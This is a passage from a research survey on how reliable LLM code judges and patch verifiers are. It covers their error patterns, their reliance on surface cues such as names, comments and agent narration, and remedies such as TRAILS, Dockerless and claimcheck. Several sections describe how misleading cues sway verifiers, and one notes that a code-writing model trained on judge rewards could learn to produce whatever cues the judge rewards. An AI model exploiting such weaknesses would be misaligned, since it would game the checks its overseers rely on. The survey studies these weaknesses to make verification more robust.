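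The judges' stated reasons fit a tendency to find fault. In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would fail. It added a requirement that the task didn't contain in another 14.1%, claimed a mistake at a boundary in 13.2%, and misread the specification in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, but this is weak evidence against surface cues because judges seldom mention the cues that influenced them. GPT-4o gave an explanation that contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected code that the explanation defended. When Gemini contradicted itself, it mostly accepted code after describing faults in it.

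A judge that rejects most code will also reject buggy code without finding the bug. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o's explanations named the right type of bug for only 59.1% of the buggy HumanEval programs it rejected. That figure probably understates how often the judges found the bug. In one example, a judge identified the faulty loop condition, `n != 12`, but the study didn't count its explanation as correct because it called the bug missing logic instead of a wrong value.

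The study also ran the judges' corrections. A filter overturned a rejection when the original program passed the tests and the correction either behaved the same or failed. Averaged over the five judges, this cut false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. A large drop was likely because the tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct solutions pass by design. But the drop also shows that most of the false rejections came with corrections that either changed nothing the tests could detect or broke working code.

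### Failure to work out what the code does

A judge may also try to follow the code and fail. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 500 tasks. In each task, the model had to say whether a C program had a given property, such as "always terminates" or "never writes outside its own memory". Formal verification tools had established the answers, and half of the programs violated their property. Bayer and colleagues removed all comments from the programs, and most of the models answered without extended reasoning.

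In one run, the models missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the 14 models tested, sorted the errors into types, and the researchers read a subset. In 44% of the missed violations, the model failed to identify the input or program path that triggers the problem. In 19%, its reasoning was wrong. For example, one program takes any non-negative whole number and subtracts 2 until it reaches zero. An odd number gets to 1, then wraps round to a huge odd number, so it never reaches zero. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrapping but incorrectly predicted that the number would eventually reach zero.

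Some of the errors had causes other than failing to follow the code. In 27% of the missed violations, the model found the problem and then dismissed it. Devstral 2, another Mistral model, correctly worked out that a program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, but applied the wrong standard and called this acceptable because it wouldn't cause a crash. In a further 8%, nearly all of them about termination, the model confused "can terminate" with "must terminate".

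The totals are lopsided because a model has to find an execution that goes wrong before it can report a violation. If it finds none, it approves the program, no matter how carefully it searched. High accuracy on sound programs is therefore poor evidence of understanding. On programs of more than 100 lines, Mistral Large 3 approved 98.5% of the sound ones but caught only 12.5% of the violations, compared with 50.2% across all lengths. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, caught 92.0% of violations across all lengths and 82.8% in the longer programs.

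This decline could reflect a failure to follow longer programs. Length is a surface cue, though, and a model biased toward accepting long programs would also miss more violations in them. Mistral Large 3's d′ falls from about 2.0 to about 1.0 on the longer programs, which suggests that it is less able to detect violations there, not just that its threshold is more lenient. The estimate is rough because it comes from about 50 programs of each kind.

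A better test would make the code longer without making its execution harder to follow, for example by adding functions that it never calls. A separate set of edits would make the execution harder to follow while adding little text, for example by making one loop depend on another. If errors increase mainly when the execution gets harder, the judge is failing to follow the code. If they increase when the code gets longer, the judge may be responding to length, although the extra text could also distract it.

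Training experiments by Bayer and colleagues offer some support for the idea that the models lacked knowledge of how programs run. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 logs of buggy programs from a symbolic execution tool, which works through a program for all possible inputs at once. Without extended reasoning, the trained model caught 56.7% of violations, up from 49.4%. Training on the same C files without the logs lowered the rate to 40.2%. With both the logs and extended reasoning, the model caught 67.3%. Its accuracy on sound programs fell from 90.7% to 78.0% because more answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

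These tasks use fixed properties instead of plain-English specifications, so they exclude some cues, such as words shared with the specification. In ordinary judging, the two causes probably often occur together, because a judge that can't follow the code may rely on names or comments. Changing the program's names or formatting would show whether it had done so.

### A false premise shared by writer and checker

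A judge can understand the code and still approve a bad program if it has false information about the task. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding one misleading sentence to programming problems. For HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) and MBPP, the sentence guaranteed that the input was already sorted. The hidden tests, which decide whether a program is correct, stayed the same.

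One problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Comparing neighbours is enough if the list is sorted. In the unsorted list 1, 5, 1.1, that method misses the closest pair, 1 and 1.1, so a program that relies on sorted input fails the hidden tests.

For each problem, a model wrote 64 programs. A checker wrote tests from the same description, and the system chose the program that passed the most of them. Because the system runs these tests, the checker isn't a code judge in the strict sense, but the tests show what it failed to consider. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the share of tests with an unsorted list fell from 40.6% to 21.8% when the description included the false guarantee. With a harmless extra sentence instead, the share was 41.8%.

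The system chose a correct program for 85.8% of problems with the original description and 72.0% with the false one. Part of this drop came from having worse programs to choose from. But the share of problems where the system chose an incorrect program even though a correct one was available also rose, from 4.7% to 12.0%. Both changes occurred in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark.

He and colleagues isolated the checker's effect by removing the false premise from the description given to the checker while keeping the programs written under that premise. This reduced the share of such wrong choices by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the checker. Having the misled checker write 30 tests instead of 5 made no difference on HumanEval+ and lowered the share by less than 3 points on MBPP.

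If a shared premise causes the judge's errors, they should cluster on programs that fail only when the premise is false, and correcting the judge's description should remove them. Renaming variables should affect the errors only if names are misleading the judge, in which case correcting the description shouldn't help.

The checker's verdict is wrong by the standard of the original task, but the checker may not have made a mistake. The description it was given said that the input was sorted, and a program that relies on this meets that description.

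He and colleagues also tried an actual code judge, which read each program and looked for unjustified assumptions. With this judge, the share of correct choices on HumanEval+ rose from 77.0% to 80.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a gain of about five problems, even though the judge's prompt contained the false sentence. The gain may not have come from the judge, because the system could now also choose from newly written programs, and a simple rule that favoured those programs did slightly better, at 81.1%.

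The model that writes an answer and the model that checks it can probably share a misunderstanding even when no misleading sentence is present. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models judged whether test cases were correct. When they judged cases they had written, most of their errors were accepting wrong ones. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had the best result on official test cases, 90%, but all of those cases were correct, so a lenient judge would also do well. A fairer comparison would have several models judge the same wrong cases. If writer and checker share misunderstandings, each model should accept more of its own wrong cases than of the others'.

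### Specifications with more than one reading

Sometimes no verdict is clearly right. A specification that asks for the average of the positive numbers in a list doesn't say what to do when there are none. One candidate returns 0 and another stops with an error. If the tests expect 0, accepting the second candidate counts as a false acceptance, even though the judge read the specification reasonably. Likewise, an objection that the analysis of false rejections counts as an added requirement may be a fair reading of a vague task.

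Ambiguity seems to be common, and it was among the main causes of the false acceptances that Crupi and colleagues examined. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, all five judges rejected more correct code on MBPP than on HumanEval when they answered only yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of correct code on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval. MBPP descriptions are typically a single sentence, while HumanEval descriptions usually include examples of inputs and outputs. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

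If an ambiguous task description caused the judge's verdict, competent human reviewers should also disagree about the candidate, and adding a sentence that resolves the ambiguity should settle the verdict. By contrast, stating what to return for an empty list would not change the verdict of a judge that had accepted the code because of its well-chosen variable names. Until someone has checked this, it seems safer to report these cases separately than to count them as the judge's errors.

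### Why some studies find judges lenient and others strict

Published error rates point in opposite directions, even for the same model.

| Study | Judge | Candidates | Correct code rejected | Incorrect code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Java functions by people and models | 28% | 50% |
| Moon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Contest solutions | 14% | 40% |
| *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, short prompt | GPT-4o | HumanEval solutions and buggy versions | 26% | 2% |
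| The same, long prompt | GPT-4o | The same | 73% | 0% |
| Bayer and colleagues | Mistral Large 3 | C programs | 2% | 50% |
| Bayer and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | C programs | 2% | 8% |

Differences between the candidate programs explain part of the conflict. Moon and colleagues used real failed contest entries, while the HumanEval bugs are deliberate changes to short, well-known functions and are probably easier to spot. GPT-4o's d′ is about 1.3 on the contest entries and 2.6 on HumanEval. But easier candidates should lower both error rates, and GPT-4o's false rejection rate was higher on HumanEval, so its threshold for accepting code must also have been stricter there.

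The prompt also shifts the threshold, as the inserted comment "correct code" did. Jin and Chen's longest prompt invited objections, but Bayer and colleagues told the models to approve a program despite other problems if it had the property in question. That instruction is right for their task, but it may have encouraged approval. The choice of model also matters, since the last two judges in the table had different results with the same programs and instructions.

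Even similar set-ups can give quite different numbers. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval was nearly twice as high in Jin and Chen's first study as in the follow-up. In the follow-up, two sets of results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the longest prompt differ by 10 percentage points.

"Lenient" and "strict" therefore describe a judge in a particular set-up. Researchers can still test either kind of judge for a shortcut by comparing two versions of the same program under identical conditions, but the test is less sensitive when the judge is very strict. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 87.9% of the correct MBPP solutions, so even a strong effect from misleading names could raise that rate by at most 12.1 percentage points.

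## Reducing reliance on surface cues

A change that makes a judge more accurate doesn't necessarily make it rely less on surface cues. The partly reliant judge in the made-up dataset of 100 candidates accepts 50% of the incorrect programs that share many words with the specification and 10% of those that share few. Suppose a remedy lowers these rates to 40% and 0%. Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but high overlap still adds 40 percentage points to the false acceptance rate. To show that reliance has fallen, researchers have to run a controlled test, such as renaming, before and after the remedy, but much of the published evidence covers only accuracy.

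### Changing the input

The most direct remedy is to remove the cue before the judge sees the code. A tool can delete the comments and replace each name that the program defines for itself with a placeholder such as `var0`, numbered in order of appearance. Call this tool N. If two candidates c and c′ differ only in their comments and local names, then

N(c) = N(c′), and so J(s, N(c)) = J(s, N(c′))

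The judge receives the same text both times, so these two cues cannot affect its verdict, and any difference between runs is random. No experiment is needed to confirm this.

The guarantee covers only what the tool removes. In Python, the description at the top of a function is usually a string, so a tool that deletes only comments will leave it in place. An error message could also contain a false claim. Length and unused functions would require separate tools.

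Removing a cue also removes any real information it carried. Judges in CodeJudgeBench did worse without the comments and explanations, and the models in the Face/Off matching task accepted fewer correct descriptions when the code had placeholders. Part of that drop probably came from the models becoming stricter, which does less harm when a judge ranks candidates that all have placeholders.

A cautious user could have the judge assess both the original and the normalised version, and run tests or ask a person when the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judgements, but it keeps the useful names and shows which verdicts depend on them.

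For software agents, the equivalent is to withhold the agent's thoughts. For the R2E-Gym verifier, removing only the thoughts and keeping the record of commands and their output seems better than showing the patch alone. It lowered selection performance by 1.4 points, which may be chance, instead of 5.2. A verifier that isn't shown the thoughts can't be influenced by them, though it can still respond to the style of the patch.

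Asking a model to disregard names is easier than removing them, but it works less well. Shen and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One gave examples of renamed code with the right answers. The other warned that names might have been altered and told the model to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores on code with misleading names improved, and scores on the original code changed little. For GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the best result with misleading names came close to the result with similar names but stayed below the result with placeholders. A renaming tool would have matched the placeholder result, because it replaces the misleading names before the model reads the code.

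### Changing the training data

Another remedy for trained verifiers is to add training examples in which relying on a surface cue would give the wrong label, such as hard negatives and correct solutions that look unusual.

Dristi and Dwyer tested this on CodeScore, the metric trained to predict test results. They took 2,026 pairs from its original training data, relabelled them by fuzzing, and replaced a growing share of them with pairs from LoCaL. They trained five models for each mixture, then tested them on 259 pairs from CodeScore's original test data and 259 LoCaL pairs from a source of programs they had kept out of training. The figures are average errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

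| Share of LoCaL pairs in training | Error on held-out LoCaL pairs | Error on original test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Training on LoCaL alone cut the error on held-out LoCaL pairs by about 85%, and replacing a tenth of the data cut it by half. Dristi and Dwyer call the study exploratory. They point out that the error on the original data hardly changed, but these small models already performed poorly on that data. The published CodeScore, trained on its full training set, has an error of 0.08 there.

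The lower error doesn't establish that the models rely less on appearance. In LoCaL, the buggy variants generally resemble the reference more closely than the working rewrites do, so a model could do well by learning the reverse of the original shortcut, that a close copy is probably broken. Such a model would give a low score to a copy of the reference with one variable renamed. The held-out programs can't expose this because they were made in the same two ways as the training programs. A better test would be to measure the correlation between scores and surface similarity again after retraining, using only pairs in which both programs work.

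A safer training set would also include close copies that work and unusual-looking programs that fail. The model then couldn't use resemblance to predict the label.

The verifier for logical translations offers better evidence that hard negatives change what a model relies on. When trained with hard negatives, it largely stopped guessing from the problem alone and got better at judging the full input. It still did well above chance when given only the translation, so it may still rely on some cues there.

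### Known cues and new ones

Nobody can list every surface cue in advance, so it matters whether a judge trained on some cues will resist others. Fine-tuning experiments by Shen and colleagues are relevant, although their models summarized code instead of judging it. They trained three small models on code with its original names, code with placeholder names, and an equal mixture of the two, but never on code with misleading names. The scores below measure how closely DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's summaries match the documentation.

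| Names in training | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Placeholders | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Equal mixture | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on the mixture, which included code with placeholder names, gave nearly the full benefit on such code but improved results on misleading names by less than a point. Training on placeholders alone helped with both. It cut the gap between original and misleading names from 9.9 points to 4.8, but lowered performance on ordinary code by 1.5 points. CodeBERT and CodeT5, two older models, showed the same pattern.

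A plausible explanation is that a model trained on the mixture can learn to rely on names when they look meaningful and to read the code more closely when they don't. Misleading names look meaningful, so the model still relies on them. If so, training a judge on some code without the cue teaches it to handle the cue's absence, but it needs examples in which the cue is wrong to learn that the cue is unreliable.

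Results for judges are mixed. CodeScaler had no special training on misleading comments, but it resisted them much better than the model it started from, which suggests that ordinary training on correct and incorrect programs can help a judge resist a cue it wasn't trained against. Aletheia's smallest judges improved only slightly when their training included misleading comments and other hard material. A cleaner test of whether resistance carries over would train a judge against some cues, such as comments and names, and then test it on others, such as length and unused functions.

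### Judging outputs instead of code

A different approach is to change what the judge has to do. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, present TRAILS, a method in which the model that gives the verdict never sees the program:

1. A model reads the specification and lists up to three scenarios that the program should handle. It also reads the code to find out how the program takes its input.
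2. The model writes inputs for each scenario, and the system runs the candidate on them. If an input crashes the program, the model gets a few chances to repair the input, and then the system discards it.
3. The model receives the specification, one input and the output that the program gave, and says whether the output is right.
4. The system accepts the program if the model approves a large enough share of the outputs.

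TRAILS runs the candidate program, so it isn't a code judge in the strict sense. But it doesn't need tests with known answers, which are hard to obtain. It also differs from the test-writing prompt that made Gemini 2.0 Flash less accurate, because that prompt required the model to predict what the program would do rather than run it.

In one example, Alice moves first in a coin game. For the input a = 2, b = 1, Alice should win, but the program prints "Bob". A judge model that read the code followed the program's logic and accepted its answer. When given only the input and the output, the model had to work out the winner from the rules and found that the output contradicted them.

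Tambon and Papadakis compared TRAILS with a prompt that asks the same model to read the code and think step by step. They tested both on a small Qwen model's solutions to LiveCodeBench problems and on human solutions to newer Codeforces problems. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for chance.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, reads code | LiveCodeBench, TRAILS | Codeforces, reads code | Codeforces, TRAILS |
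|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Devstral Small 24B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

TRAILS did better in all six comparisons, but it used 12 to 22 times as many tokens. Part of the gain might come from asking many questions instead of one, so a majority vote over a dozen ordinary verdicts would have been a fairer baseline. Tambon and Papadakis chose the 80% approval threshold because it worked best on these same datasets. All three models answered without extended reasoning, so the gain may be smaller for newer judges that reason at length.

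The final verdict can't depend directly on names or comments, since the model doesn't see them at that stage. They could still influence it indirectly through the first two steps, where the model reads the code to learn how to run it. The published comparison didn't vary any surface cue, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from relying less on such cues. The improvement could be explained just by the model no longer having to trace the program.

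Discarding inputs that crash the program can cause TRAILS to miss bugs. One program, meant to find the fewest steps that turn x into y, recursed without end whenever x was larger than y. TRAILS generated inputs for that scenario, but each one crashed the program, so the system discarded them and accepted the program based on the remaining scenarios. TRAILS can also fail to generate the scenario that matters. And because the verdict depends entirely on the specification, a false premise in it would mislead TRAILS just as it misled the test-writing checkers.

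### Exploring the repository first

Whether a patch to a large project works may depend on the code around it. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) introduces a verifier that reads this code before judging the patch, without running any of it. The verifier receives the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch known to be correct. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. For each question, a separate agent searches the project's files and reports what it finds. The verifier then reads the answers along with both patches and predicts a single token, 1 or 0.

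Zeng and colleagues trained Dockerless from Qwen3.5-9B on 3,700 issues. They used a larger model, GLM-5, to produce examples of the whole procedure and kept only the examples whose verdict matched the tests. On 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, half of them correct, Dockerless reached an AUC of 81.0 out of 100. GPT-5.4, which saw the issue and both patches but did not explore, reached 75.9. The best earlier trained verifier reached 66.7, and R2E-Gym's reached 64.3.

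Exploration accounts for only a small part of this lead. When Zeng and colleagues had the trained verifier skip the questions, its AUC was still 78.3. It peaked at 81.0 with four questions and was 79.6 with six. An AUC near 80 on 500 attempts has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the 2.7-point gain from four questions is somewhat uncertain. The reference patch is an obvious possible explanation for the rest of the lead over the R2E-Gym verifier, which works without one.

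Zeng and colleagues say that earlier verifiers use only "surface-level information", by which they mean that those verifiers don't inspect the project. A verifier that does inspect the project may still rely on names or style. The reference patch may also bring back an older problem, because a verifier that has one can reward code for resembling it.

In one reported example, a patch to the plotting library Matplotlib passed its tests. It fixed the colour of a label with a short inline condition, while the reference introduced a helper variable. An earlier verifier scored the patch 0.035, but Dockerless scored it 0.996 after its agents confirmed that the fix covered both axes. A systematic test of whether Dockerless relies on resemblance to the reference would need many such patches, together with near copies of the reference that contain a bug.

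Training also provides some indirect evidence, because a code-writing model could learn to produce whatever surface cues the judge rewards. Zeng and colleagues trained an agent for 50 steps with rewards from Dockerless, and the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved rose from 60.6% to 62.0%. Rewards from real tests brought it to 62.4%, and rewards from the best earlier verifier left it at 60.6%. The agent evidently didn't sacrifice correctness for appearance in 50 steps, though longer training would give it more opportunity to do so.

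### Reading the code without knowing the task

A judge who knows what a text is supposed to say may read it that way, and *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) deals with this subtler influence. The tool judges formal specifications rather than programs. A formal specification states in a precise language what a program must guarantee, so that a verifier can prove that the program satisfies it. The proof is worth little if the specification is wrong. *claimcheck* gives the example of a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order, which a program can satisfy by always returning an empty list.

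The tool uses two models. One restates the formal specification in plain English, without access to the original requirement. The other compares this restatement with the requirement, without access to the formal specification. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array. The first model's restatement was that the result contains everything except the last element, and the second model detected the difference.

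Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. Most of the formal texts are mathematical theorems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, and the other 362 are specifications of small programs in Dafny. About a third of the pairs contain a rewrite that changes the form but not the meaning, such as adding a double negation, so a judge can't do well just by noticing edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the restatements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the verdicts. The figures are balanced accuracies.

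| What the judge sees | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and formal text | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Requirement, restatement and formal text, with the list | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Requirement and restatement, with the list | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

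The two-step method scores 4 to 6 points higher than the single judge in the second row, which is the fair comparison because that judge gets the same advice. The judge does worse in every language when it is also shown the formal text.

Amster and colleagues also tested the suspected cause, which most studies of remedies do not do. When they let the first model see the requirement, the share of wrong specifications that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 points, and the tool accepted at least as many of the right ones. Seeing the requirement apparently made the model's restatements drift towards it.

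The evidence on harmless rewrites is less clear. The tool accepted 77% to 90% of them, depending on the language, compared with 64% to 82% for the single judge. But it also accepted more of the unedited specifications, and in Lean it caught fewer wrong ones, so part of the increase comes from greater leniency. The tool wasn't just matching rewrites against the list it was given, since deleting some of them from the list changed balanced accuracy by less than a point.

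The benefit shrinks as the judge gets stronger. When the judge also saw the formal text, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 19 to 25 points over a plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already scored above 91% in every language, gained at most 4 points and did about as well with the list alone.

Someone could adapt the method to programs by having one model describe the code without seeing the specification, and another compare that description with the specification. The first model couldn't read the specification's wording into the code, but names in the code could still mislead it. In the Face/Off study, summaries of code with misleading names drifted towards what those names suggested, so the names would need normalising first. A plain-English summary of a long program might also leave out the one wrong comparison that makes the program fail.

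### Adding execution

Running the code is the only remedy that gives a judge evidence that comments and names cannot alter. However, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that setting up each project takes a lot of work and that the resulting signals can be sparse or brittle. Jain and colleagues therefore combined running code with a model's judgement. Besides the R2E-Gym verifier, they trained an agent to write tests for each issue and ran the project's existing tests to catch patches that broke something else.

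Each kind of check has a weakness that the other can partly cover. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones, so many patches tie. A few tests were even harmful, failing correct patches and passing incorrect ones. The verifier rarely produces ties, but it can be swayed by what the agent says about its work. The combined score for a patch is

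score = v + t, if v is among the n highest verifier scores for that problem; otherwise the patch is out

where v is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and t is the number of new tests that the patch passes. Patches that do worse on the existing tests also drop out. Because one more passed test adds a full point, the verifier can't overrule the tests among the patches that remain. It only decides which patches get that far and which one wins a tie.

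With 26 attempts per problem in SWE-bench Verified, the results in 2025 were as follows:

| How the patch is chosen | Chosen patch passes |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Verifier only | 42.8% |
| Tests only | 43.7% |
| Verifier and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Verifier and all tests, without the limit to the n highest | 49.8% |
| Verifier and all tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

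Either method alone achieves about 30% of the possible improvement, and the combination achieves 55%. Selection improves greatly, but the verifier hasn't changed, so it relies on the agent's narration as much as before. The tests only limit how much this reliance affects the final choice. The verifier may still remove a correct patch with a hesitant log before the test results are used, and if two patches tie, it may choose the one with the more confident summary.

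Shum and colleagues mention that DeepSWE, another 2025 system, also selected better patches by combining both kinds of check, and *LatentSift* (2026) still builds on such combinations. More recent scores for them are hard to find, and it isn't clear how much they would help the agents of 2026, which solve far more problems on the first attempt.

Judges that don't run code have improved. In *SWE-World* (2026), a verifier writes the test report it expects before it scores a patch. Choosing among eight attempts, it raised an agent's result on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while the R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4% on the same attempts. *SWE-World* credits the predicted report, but its verifier is also more than twice the size of R2E-Gym's and was trained differently. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax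 M2.5. Its choices passed 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone and 84.4% for a perfect choice. They achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over picking at random. Since the attempts came from different models, recognising which model wrote each one could have helped.
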